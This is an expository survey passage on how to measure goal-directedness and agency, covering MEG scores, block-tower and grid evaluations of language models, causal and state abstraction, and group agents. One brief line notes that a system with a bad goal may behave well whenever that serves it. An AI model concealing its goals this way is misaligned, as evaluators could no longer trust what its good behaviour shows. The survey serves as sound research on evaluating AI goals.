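A graded score may suit borderline cases better than a yes or no. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose one called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better a candidate goal predicts a policy's actions than random guessing does. The goal is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and the calculation also requires a model of how actions lead to outcomes.

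To get predictions from a goal, they have to say how a system with that goal would behave if it were less than perfect. For each level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the level. In a single decision, this policy chooses action a in situation s with probability

π_β(a | s) = exp(β · E[U | a, s]) / Σ_a′ exp(β · E[U | a′, s]),

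where E[U | a, s] is the expected utility of the action and β measures competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. With several decisions, the utility of an action also includes what the system can expect to gain later. The score is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/n) ) ],

where n is the number of available actions and the sum runs over the decisions.

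Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting β gives the same 80% chance, for an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives log(1/2) = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They mention that policies that do worse than chance could be given negative scores. In a simple model with one decision, where the room is either too cold or too warm, a correctly wired thermostat always moves the temperature towards 20 °C and scores 0.69. If it is connected to a cooler, it always does the wrong thing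 but still scores 0.69.

Larger trials used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where a wind sometimes blows the system towards a cliff. The system gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for falling off the cliff, and loses 1 for each other step. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when the goal was a region of two, three and four squares. An easy goal gives weaker evidence because many policies would reach it by accident.

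They also had a neural network search for the utility function that best predicted the policy. With this search, the scores stayed between 32 and 35 for all four goal regions. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the search found a narrower goal, which rewarded only those squares and predicted the policy better than the goal the designer had in mind.

Noise had a surprisingly large effect. A policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 against the true reward, but 26.1 against the best utility function the network could find. This is probably because π_β makes most of its mistakes where they lose little reward, whereas random mistakes are just as common beside the cliff as elsewhere. So a system may have the goal and still score low because its mistakes are of a different kind from π_β's.

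MEG also depends on which outcomes the goal may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one can always invent a goal of taking exactly those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on its goals for the text it writes would tell us little. But if the system's goal concerns something that nobody thought to measure, the score may be misleadingly low.

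If a system can influence a variable T only through another variable S, its MEG score is provably at least as high for S as for T, provided that the utility function may be any function of the chosen variable. For example, a system working towards something next week must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow, so observers needn't wait until next week. But this also means that MEG can't separate what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means, which the causal test does by cutting the link between them.

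MacDermott and colleagues designed MEG partly to avoid problems with that test. The test is hard to run in practice, and its result depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. A causal model of the same mouse can include or omit these labels, and the test finds an agent only when they are included. They concede that MEG has a drawback the causal test lacks, since a goal that predicts behaviour in familiar situations may fail to predict it when the situations change.

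### Measurements on language models

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (E[R] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random]),

where R is the system's result, R_random is what random actions would achieve, and R_full is what the system would achieve if it used its abilities fully. A weak system that does its best scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. If random choices gave towers 14 cm high on average, full use of a model's abilities gave 18 cm and the model's own towers averaged 16 cm, it would score 0.5.

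The researchers estimated R_full by giving models parts of a task separately. In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, with no limit on measurements, and recorded its errors. They then simulated choosing the two tallest blocks using height estimates with errors of that size. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random changes to its actions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

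Most of the eight Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they too appeared to fall somewhat short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Two of its readings, 10.17 and 10.29 cm, differed by far less than the error in a single reading. Three of the five readings were above 10 cm, which was more than any block's true height.

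The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and the order mostly held on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. This suggests that the score measures something fairly general about a model, although all the tasks involved blocks. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it", but it still fell well short of what it would have achieved with full use of its abilities.

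These results are now mostly of interest for the method. The models are several generations old, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, because those models often invented the environment's replies. The scoring also relies on the assumption that models try harder on the short subtasks than on the full task, so a model that made little effort on both could get a high score.

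Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, could reach a goal square in a grid. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from open floors to mazes, and the model was given the whole grid as text. It chose the best move less often as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference.

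They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. With the door removed, so that the key did nothing, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and 76% of runs without it, but with about a hundred runs of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

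Removing the door is close to the causal test, because it changes what picking up the key achieves. The model changed its behaviour in most runs without retraining, which seems to make the trained model an agent, unlike the frozen policies that Kenton and colleagues had in mind. However, the model could tell from the text that the door was gone, so one could also say that it followed the same fixed policy on a different input. Which description is right depends on whether the door counts as a mechanism or as part of what the model observes, so the labelling problem that MacDermott and colleagues raised is a practical one for language models.

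Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A wrong move may therefore come from a wrong map rather than a weak goal, and it is hard to tell which from the moves alone.

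### Why behaviour alone does not fix a goal

The tower-building results have more than one explanation. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly. A model that takes one measurement per block may therefore be putting little effort into building a tall tower, or it may be fully pursuing two goals, a tall tower and a short answer.

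Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer can see at most the policy π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π, because a planner can output π for every reward function.

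A mouse that always goes to the cheese could therefore be any of the following:

- a mouse that wants cheese and plans well
- a mouse that hates cheese and always picks the worst action for its own goal
- a mouse that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule
- a mouse that wants only to make exactly these movements, and makes them

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual response, choosing the simplest explanation, doesn't work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Any such program also yields the policy with hardly any extra code, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. The fixed rule and the wish to make exactly these movements are already about that short. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify what the person wants and how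 they fall short of it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish wanting cheese from hating it. These claims depend on the programming language, since one can always invent a language in which the true explanation is short, but Armstrong and Mindermann make a good case that they hold for any reasonable language.

If no reward function can be ruled out, then whatever an assistant does for the person, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible. Watching the person in more situations may not help. It would help if the person were known to act optimally, but a sufficiently odd planner can fit any behaviour in any number of situations.

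Interventions rule out some of these alternatives. If the experimenter moves the cheese and the mouse follows it, then the mouse isn't just trying to repeat its old movements or following a rule that ignores the cheese's location. This is the main advantage of the causal test over the two scores that use existing behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that running MEG on a system under intervention might give it the same advantage. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that, in ideal cases, a system's choices under many interventions can also reveal what it knows about causes and effects.

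The causal test only partly avoids this problem. A mouse that hates cheese but always picks the worst action would also follow the cheese when it moved. Only the assumption that agents respond optimally rules this mouse out. One larger fixed rule, with the cheese's position as an extra input, could also describe the adapting mouse. Every test has to assume something about how goals lead to actions. Orseau and colleagues assume mostly optimal choices with occasional random errors. MEG assumes π_β but allows negative β, so it can't tell wanting from hating. Everitt and colleagues avoid the question by stating the goal in the prompt, so they don't measure any other goals the model may have.

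These assumptions are often reasonable. People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that they share assumptions about how people plan. The same assumptions may not fit an AI system.

### A goal behind two batches of decisions

If those assumptions hold, a goal can be a natural latent. In an illustrative example, a shopper wants either low prices or short walks, and an observer considers the two goals equally likely. On each trip, the shopper chooses between a cheap shop far away and an expensive one nearby. Given the goal, each choice is independent of the others and matches the goal 90% of the time.

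Before seeing any trips, the observer has one bit of uncertainty about the goal. One trip makes one of the goals 90% likely, which leaves

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Five trips leave much less uncertainty, about 0.043 bits on average. All five favour the same goal 59% of the time, which makes the odds for that goal 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1. They split four to one 33% of the time, for odds of 729 to 1, and three to two the other 8%, for odds of only 9 to 1. Most of the average uncertainty comes from the three-to-two splits.

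Let X₁ be five trips in one week and X₂ five trips in the next. Either week alone determines the goal to within 0.043 bits, so the goal is approximately redundant. The two weeks are independent given the goal, so the goal also mediates exactly between them. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, another observer who makes the same predictions and whose latents mediate between the weeks can determine the goal to within about 0.09 bits. With one trip per week, the bound would be 0.94 bits out of a possible 1, which guarantees almost nothing.

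Redundancy fails if both goals recommend the same action. Suppose a sale in the first week makes the nearby shop the cheapest. The shopper then goes there whatever the goal is, and the observer still has one bit of uncertainty about the goal after all five trips. If only one of the five trips involves a real choice between price and distance, 0.47 bits remain. More weeks with the sale on would not reduce this uncertainty. Tests of an AI system can fail in the same way. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with a bad goal may behave well whenever that serves the goal.

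Mediation fails if a shared belief also affects the decisions. Suppose that once a week the shopper decides whether to take the bus to work, and this depends on whether they believe the buses are reliable. The observer considers the two beliefs equally likely, and the shopper acts on their belief 90% of the time. Someone who knows the shopper's goal can still use the first week's bus decision to predict the second week's, because the two agree 82% of the time. The weeks therefore share about 0.32 bits of information that the goal doesn't explain. The goal is still redundant, so other observers can still work it out, but only the goal and the belief together mediate between the weeks.

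A false belief can also hide the goal. If the shopper wants low prices but wrongly thinks the nearby shop is the cheap one, they will usually go there in both weeks, just like someone who wants short walks. Watching more trips would not show which goal the shopper has. Telling them the real prices probably would, since a shopper who wants low prices would then start walking to the distant shop.

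## Keeping the same agent when the level of description changes

A shopper's desire for low prices can help predict their shopping trips, but a biologist with enough data could predict the same trips from the shopper's neurons alone. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, ask when a model of beliefs, desires and intentions is a faithful abstraction of a model of the neurons. For it to be faithful, the two models' predictions must match, both for this week's trips and for what would happen if something changed, such as the prices or the shopper's choice.

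### Acting first or summarising first

An abstraction map is a function that sends each low-level state or action to its high-level counterpart. Let f be the map for states and g the map for actions. Write T_L(s, a) for the state that follows when a system in low-level state s takes action a, and T_H for the same thing at the high level. The two levels are consistent if

f(T_L(s, a)) = T_H(f(s), g(a))

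for every s and a. On the left, the system acts and the observer then summarises the result. On the right, the observer summarises first and works out the result at the high level. If the outcome is a matter of chance, each side is a probability distribution over high-level states, and the two distributions must match.

The thermostat shows how a summary can fail this condition. Suppose a room warms by 0.2 °C a minute with the heater on and cools by 0.1 °C a minute with it off, and f keeps only the temperature. Two rooms at 20.0 °C, one with the heater on and one with it off, then have the same summary. A minute later they are at 20.2 °C and 19.9 °C, so no rule based on temperature alone can predict both. If f also keeps the state of the heater, the electrician's switch rule can predict both.

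This condition covers what each action leads to but not which action the system takes. For a description to keep the same agent, the choice has to carry over as well. If π_L and π_H are the policies at the two levels, then

g(π_L(s)) = π_H(f(s)).

The action the system picks at the low level must be a version of the action that the high-level policy picks from the summary. A summary can satisfy the equation for what each action leads to without satisfying the one for which action is picked. For example, as long as a car has petrol, its position on a map is enough to predict where each turn leads, but not which turn the driver will take, because that depends on whether they need to refuel.

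*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) proves that if one model exactly summarises a second, and the second exactly summarises a third, then the first exactly summarises the third. A researcher could therefore link a description of molecules to one of goals through an intermediate description of circuits, checking each step separately. In practice the summaries are approximate, and their errors can add up from one step to the next.

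### Why watching is not enough

Doctors once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments with diets that changed it gave contradictory results. Rubenstein and colleagues use this as their example of a summary that fails. The total is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk, and HDL cholesterol, which lowers it. A diet can raise the total by raising either one.

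Observation alone might not reveal the problem, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a person's risk score is LDL minus HDL, and everyone in some population has three times as much LDL as HDL. A person with a total of 200 then has 150 of LDL and 50 of HDL, for a score of 100. The score is always half the total, so the total predicts it perfectly. Now suppose a diet raises this person's total to 220. The predicted score is 110, but the actual score is 120 if the diet added LDL and 80 if it added HDL. "Raise the total by 20" covers two low-level interventions with opposite effects, so no high-level prediction can be right for both.

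The formal condition therefore has to cover interventions. Let τ be the map from low-level to high-level states, and ω the map from low-level to high-level interventions. In the definition of Rubenstein and colleagues, a high-level model Y is an exact transformation of a low-level model X if

τ(P_X^do(i)) = P_Y^do(ω(i))

for every intervention i that the modeller allows, including doing nothing. P_X^do(i) is the distribution of the low-level variables after intervention i, and applying τ to it gives the distribution of their summaries.

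They also require ω to preserve order. If one low-level intervention adds to another, the same must be true of their high-level counterparts. Without this rule, a low-level system with no interventions could correspond to a high-level system that has already been altered.

Averages pass the test only under a fairly strict condition. Suppose two heaters warm two rooms. Each unit of power warms the nearer room by 2 °C and the other by 1 °C, so each heater adds 3 °C in total across the two rooms. The average warming is then three times the average power, regardless of how the power is split between the heaters. If one heater added 5 °C in total, two settings with the same average power could give different average temperatures. For linear models, Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which requires every low-level cause to have the same total effect.

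A summary can also stop being exact when the modeller allows more interventions. The resident's description of the thermostat stays accurate when someone opens a window, but not when someone replaces the heater with a cooler. Kenton and colleagues' test relies on changes like that replacement, so a description that is accurate for every everyday intervention may not be enough to determine whether a system is an agent.

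### Maps that pass too easily

Beckers and Halpern argue that two models can be related by an exact transformation and still differ in important ways. One reason is that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a difference. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end, and flipping either switch always turns the lamp on or off. If someone sets the upper switch by tossing a coin, the lamp is on half the time, whatever the lower switch's position. A high-level model in which the lower switch does nothing therefore gives the right probabilities, both when people observe that switch and when they set it. This model counts as an exact transformation, even though flipping the lower switch always changes the lamp.

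They fix this by requiring the condition to hold whatever the probabilities of the background conditions. If the coin always landed heads, the lamp would follow the lower switch, and the model without the connection would fail. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a related loophole, in which a map rearranges equally probable low-level states. The result can pass as exact even if the rearrangement has no causal meaning.

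The other reason is that the modeller may choose the intervention map separately from the state map. Beckers and Halpern instead derive the intervention map from the state map. A low-level intervention has a high-level counterpart only if summarising the low-level states it allows gives exactly the states that some high-level intervention allows.

Their voting example shows what this rules out. A campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements to influence 99 voters, who fall into three groups of 33. The high-level model keeps only the number of yes votes in each group and who won. Running an advertisement is the same intervention at both levels, but making voter 3 vote yes has no high-level equivalent, because that voter's group could then have anywhere from 1 to 33 yes votes, whereas a high-level intervention would fix the group's total at one number. The abstraction therefore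 makes no prediction about this intervention. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) adopts the stricter definition for the same reason, that exact transformations are arguably too flexible.

Beckers and Halpern expect a still stricter kind, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. It sorts the low-level variables into separate groups and computes each high-level variable from its own group. The definition in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) also allows a leftover group that no high-level variable depends on.

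A constructive abstraction would require the shopper's belief about prices and their desire for low prices to have separate neurons, but in a brain or an artificial network the same units might carry both. A strong abstraction is looser: it takes all the potential interventions in a model into account but doesn't require separate groups. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. Failing to find separate places in a network for a goal and a belief would therefore not prove that the goal description is wrong.

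### High-level actions as low-level programs

"Deliver the parcel" is one action to a manager and several to a driver, so a map that pairs single actions with single actions is too simple for most agents. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, instead use a refinement mapping, which assigns each high-level action a low-level program that carries it out, and each high-level fact a low-level condition under which it is true.

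In their example, a driver takes shipment 123 from a warehouse to a café. The mapping includes

deliver = unload, then get a signature

delivered = unloaded and signed.

At the high level, the driver can deliver a shipment once it is at its destination, and it then counts as delivered. At the low level, the driver can unload the shipment under the same condition. Unloading lets the driver get a signature, after which the shipment is "unloaded and signed". So the program of unloading and then getting a signature can run whenever the high-level action is possible, and its result corresponds to "delivered".

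This agreement depends on the details of the low-level rules. If getting a signature also required someone to be at the café, the levels would disagree, because the high-level rule would allow deliveries that the driver couldn't complete. The levels have to agree only when a program has finished. If a driver unloads the shipment and leaves without a signature, no high-level action describes what the driver did.

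In their definition, two situations match if they agree on every high-level fact, the same high-level actions are possible in both, and those actions always lead to situations that also match. A theory at either level may leave some facts open and so allow several possible worlds. The abstraction is sound if every world the low-level theory allows matches one that the high-level theory allows. It is complete if every world the high-level theory allows matches one that the low-level theory allows.

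Soundness guarantees that if the high-level theory implies that a sequence of actions will achieve a goal, the low-level theory implies that some way of carrying out the sequence will achieve it too. All the ways of carrying out a high-level action have the same high-level effects, so a planner can choose how to carry out each action in turn without going back. With three actions and ten ways of performing each, the planner considers at most 30 options instead of 1,000 combinations.

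An abstraction is complete if, whenever the low-level theory implies that some way of carrying out a high-level sequence of actions achieves a high-level goal, the high-level theory also implies that the sequence achieves it. A planner can therefore find every such plan using only the high-level theory. If the abstraction is complete but not sound, the planner still has to check each plan at the low level.

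The abstraction in the café example is sound but not complete. The high-level theory doesn't specify whether shipment 123 has priority, so it doesn't rule out a plan that uses route B, which is closed to priority shipments. The low-level theory specifies that 123 is an express shipment, and express shipments aren't allowed to use the roads that make up route B. Adding the shipment's priority and a full list of routes to the high-level theory makes the abstraction both sound and complete.

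A sound and complete abstraction preserves the driver's possible actions and their consequences, but not which action the driver will choose. If the goal is just to deliver the shipment, a planner can pursue it at the high level without losing anything. But a driver who also wants to save fuel might care which roads make up a route, and the high-level theory leaves out the roads. In that case, the abstraction meets the consistency condition for outcomes but not the one for policies.

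The framework also takes the high-level description as given. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, point out that a domain usually has several abstractions, each suited to a different purpose. They gave GPT-4o a detailed planning problem and a purpose in plain English, and asked it for an abstract version. It did almost perfectly when it only had to drop a detail, such as the view from a hotel room, but made more mistakes when it had to combine steps, such as entering a username and then a password, into one action. The need to state a purpose counts somewhat against the idea that an agent has one natural high-level description, though the descriptions suited to many purposes might still be mostly the same.

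### Merging situations that call for the same action

A state abstraction merges situations, so that a decision-maker treats them as one. Li, Walsh and Littman's *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006) compares such merges by what the merged states have in common. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task in which the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and reward.) Three of the possible requirements matter most here:

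- **Same predictions.** For each action, the merged states give the same reward and the same chance of moving to each merged state.
- **Same action values.** For each action, the merged states give the same expected total reward, assuming the best choices afterwards.
- **Same best action.** One action is best in all the merged states, though its value may differ between them.

Each requirement follows from the one above it and allows more merging. For example, suppose action A gives a reward of 10 immediately in one state, while in another it gives nothing at first but leads to a guaranteed reward of 10 on the next step. If we merge these states, we can no longer predict the next reward from A, but A has a value of 10 in both.

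A description can preserve the best action while keeping very little detail about the state. Suppose two states are equally common, and action A yields a reward of 10 in one and 2 in the other, while action B yields 0 in both. A decision-maker who merges the two states expects A to yield 6, which is wrong by 4 every time, but still chooses A and loses no reward.

Now suppose action A gives a reward of 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, while B gives 0 in the first and 10 in the second. A decision-maker who can tell the states apart gets 10 every time, but one who merges them expects 5 from either action and gets 5 on average whatever they do. The forecasts are hardly worse than before, off by 5 instead of 4, but merging the states halves the average reward.

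A general bound on the loss has the same blind spot. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, show that merging states in a task of H steps costs at most

H · η_R + ½ · H² · η_P

per attempt. Here η_R is the largest difference in reward between merged states for the same action. η_P is the largest difference in their chances of moving to each merged state, added up over those states. In the one-step examples, only the rewards differ, so the bound is 8 for the harmless merge and 10 for the costly one. It is a good guide to the worst case, but it can't tell which of these two merges is safe.

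The requirements also differ in whether a system can still learn the best policy. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates each action's value and updates the estimate using the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. If merged states share their action values, every update to an estimate has the same correct target on average, whichever of the merged states produced it. Q-learning therefore still finds the best policy, given enough experience. This also holds if merged states share their predictions, because they then share their action values too.

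Q-learning can miss the best policy when merged states share only their best action. Suppose we add an earlier choice to the harmless merge, where A gives a reward of 10 in one state and 2 in the other. Going left gives no immediate reward and leads to the state where A gives 10. Going right gives 1 immediately and leads to the state where A gives 2. The best policy is to go left and then choose A, for a total of 10. After the merge, both directions appear to lead to the same state, so Q-learning gives it a single value and learns to go right for the extra 1, ending up with a total of 3. The learner could have represented the best policy, since it still distinguishes left from right, but its updates lead it away from that policy. A method that recorded the total reward of whole attempts would find the best policy, because going left and then choosing A gives a higher total.

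According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020), an abstraction should still be able to represent near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to construct, and make planning or learning faster. The left-or-right example meets the first requirement but still misleads Q-learning, so preserving an agent requires checking how it chooses actions as well as which actions it chooses.

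### When the better predictor makes the worse choice

In October 2026, Kandemir and Çelikok proved that choosing an abstraction for predictive fit can lead a learner to make the harmful kind of merge. Their example has four states. From the start state, either action leads to state U or state V with equal probability. Action A in U and action B in V each have a small chance of reaching a prize state, which gives a reward of 1 per step until the attempt ends. Every other move lands in U or V at random. The learner chooses between an abstraction that keeps U and V separate and one that merges them.

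The learner scores each abstraction by how well it predicts its own next label. If U and V share a label, the next label is nearly always the same as the last, so it is easy to predict. If they have separate labels, each move between them is as unpredictable as a coin toss, which lowers the score by about 0.69 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits of information). Whatever the learner does, the lead of the merged abstraction, in which U and V share a label, grows by at least 0.44 nats per attempt, apart from a fixed allowance at the beginning.

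Merging U and V roughly halves the reward. With attempts of ten steps, choosing the right action gives a 1 in 32 chance of reaching the prize. A learner that can tell U from V collects an average reward of about 1.05 per attempt, while one that can't chooses the right action only half the time and collects about 0.54.

More experience doesn't help, because the learner's labels fit the merged abstraction perfectly. The learner is equally likely to be in U or V at every step, so A and B seem to have the same small chance of success. Exploring more doesn't reveal the error either, as long as the learner chooses its actions from the merged labels, because the evidence is only in the unmerged states.

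For 100,000 attempts of ten steps each, at 95% confidence, the proof guarantees losses only after about 25,000 attempts, though the failure would probably start much sooner. Kandemir and Çelikok credit AI systems with finding the counterexamples behind their results, but this counterexample is simple enough to check by hand.

The result applies to learners that predict their own labels. Some current designs resemble these learners, such as joint-embedding predictive architectures, which predict an internal summary of what comes next instead of the raw input. Designers add safeguards to stop such a system from giving everything the same label, but these wouldn't exclude the merged abstraction, because it uses three labels.

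Predicting the raw observations avoids this failure, because a model that predicts them well must distinguish U from V where the difference matters. It can cause another problem in active inference, an approach from neuroscience in which an agent values information as well as reward. Kandemir and Çelikok describe a task where the worse of two actions leads to many states that look different but give the same reward. Their active inference agent keeps choosing that action because it still has something to learn about what those states look like.

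They fix this by scoring abstractions by the value of actions. GOLF, an existing algorithm, considers every value function that some candidate abstraction can express. It keeps those that predict the reward plus the value of the next state almost as well as the best alternative, and acts on the most optimistic of them. Every candidate has to predict the same quantity, so no abstraction can score better by having an easier target. In the example, a value function that merges U and V can't represent that A succeeds only in U, so GOLF eventually drops it. GOLF's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, provided that the right abstraction is among the candidates, each attempt starts in the same state, and rewards depend only on what the right abstraction keeps.

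An abstraction that is natural for prediction therefore need not preserve action selection. Knowing whether the system is in U or V at one step gives no information about where it will be later, so a natural latent between early and late observations would leave out this distinction, even though the best action depends on it. Two observers could share all their natural latents over time and both lack the variable the agent uses to choose.

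A description that leaves out such a variable can hide the fact that a system is an agent. In the earlier example, A pays 10 and B pays 0 in the first state, and the payoffs are swapped in the second. Suppose a system always picks the action that pays. An observer who can tell the states apart would give it the maximum score of 0.69 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. An observer who merges the states sees it pick A half the time and B half the time in what looks like one situation. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 5, so the goal predicts the choices no better than random guessing does, and the score is 0. This observer could still discover the mistake by recording the payoffs, since the system gets 10 every time and a random one would average 5.

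## Agents made of smaller agents

The parts of an agent can be agents too. Foraging harvester ants follow scent trails and lay more scent when they are carrying food. No ant directs the others, but if someone moves the food or blocks a path, the colony finds another route. A firm similarly switches suppliers when prices rise, though most of its employees may only be trying to finish their own work. A crowd in a shopping centre also consists of agents, but the crowd as a whole doesn't seem to pursue a goal.

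Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague on systems of interacting humans and AIs, uses Dennett's standard to distinguish the colony from the crowd. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he counts a group as an agent if it is useful to describe the whole group in terms of goals and beliefs. He is most interested in cases where such a description is useful for both the whole and its parts, and he admits he has no satisfactory account of why some groups are like this and others are not. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that fully automated corporations could become group agents with goals distinct from those of the AI systems inside them, an idea it takes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit.

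### What a theory would have to express

Kulveit wants a theory in which the whole and its parts are objects of the same type, so that the same mathematics applies to a person, a department and a firm. Objects at every level must have something like intentions. The theory must also be able to describe conflicts between levels, such as a whole that gains agency by reducing its members' agency.

In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit gives the example of a cult. The members approve of what they do, so their utility functions match the cult's, and comparing the two reveals no conflict. Yet the members seem to have lost some of their agency. Kulveit would also like a way to write down what it means for a corporation to want more loyal employees.

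Voting theory describes only how influence passes from members to the group. It combines the voters' preferences into a decision or a contract, which has no beliefs or desires of its own. Market models describe influence in both directions, because traders set prices and prices affect traders. But traders in these models interact only by buying and selling, and Kulveit thinks this is too limited to describe how people in a firm, or parts of a mind, deal with each other.

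A reader of Kulveit's essay proposed a toy test for whether a group has intentions of its own. A decision shows intent if some set of beliefs and some utility function would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both flip. Each player could intend to flip, because flipping is the best choice for someone who wants the two results to match and expects the other player to counter any fixed choice. But the pair can't intend both flips, because they give an even mix of four results, and the pair would do at least as well by picking its favorite. If both players choose heads, the pair could intend that, because it could want two heads.

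### A majority with no ranking

Suppose three partners in a firm vote on which city to open an office in. Ann ranks the cities A > B > C, Ben ranks them B > C > A, and Cara ranks them C > A > B. Each ranking is consistent, but by votes of two to one, the firm prefers A to B (Ann and Cara), B to C (Ann and Ben), and C to A (Ben and Cara).

No utility function can represent these preferences, because A would need a higher value than B, B a higher value than C, and C a higher value than A. The firm can also be exploited. If it starts with A and each majority will pay €1,000 for a switch it wants, someone can sell the firm C, then B, then A again, leaving it with the option it started with and €3,000 less.

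MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose each pair of cities comes up equally often. A utility function that makes one of the three votes easier to predict makes another harder. The best compromise gives every city the same value, which predicts the votes no better than chance, so the firm scores 0. Ann, choosing alone, would score the maximum of 0.69 per vote.

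The firm may still pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test for systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. Suppose the partners vote first between A and B, and then between the winner and C, and they choose C. If they then learn that C floods every spring and all three rank it last, the same procedure gives A. The firm's choice therefore depends on its expected effects, even though no single goal explains its choices. It also depends on the order of the votes, because with the original rankings, the city left out of the first vote always wins.

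The example also shows why Kulveit wants the same type of object at every level. If the firm joins an alliance whose members vote by ranking projects, it may have no ranking to submit.

### Committees, markets and contracts

A committee can avoid such circles by requiring unanimity. In Wentworth's *Why Subagents?*, every member can veto a change, so the committee never moves to an option that any member likes less, and nobody can charge it for going round in a circle. Wentworth also argues the converse, that any preferences over finitely many options that contain no circles can be represented by such a committee, with each member maximising a utility function. He left choices under uncertainty as an open problem. However, requiring unanimity can block every move. Ann, Ben and Cara disagree about every pair of cities, so their firm would never move under this rule.

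Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Traders refuse deals that leave them worse off, so outsiders can't easily drain money from the market. But the assets the market holds depend on which traders are rich, which depends on past events. After an oil boom, the traders who bet on oil have more money, so the market may hold different assets even if prices return to their old levels. No utility function over prices and assets describes this behaviour. On this view, a system can act coherently without having a single goal.

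Four years later, Wentworth and a co-author withdrew part of this claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. John ranks the toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, while David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. Both would accept a change from mushroom to pepperoni, but John vetoes any change to anchovy and David vetoes any change away from it.

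They can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John promises to allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises to allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now rank pepperoni above anchovy above mushroom, as a single utility maximiser could. The contract might hurt one of them if one kind of swap came up more often than the other, so they draw lots to decide which promises take effect, with odds that keep anchovy as common as before. Overall, some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, which both prefer.

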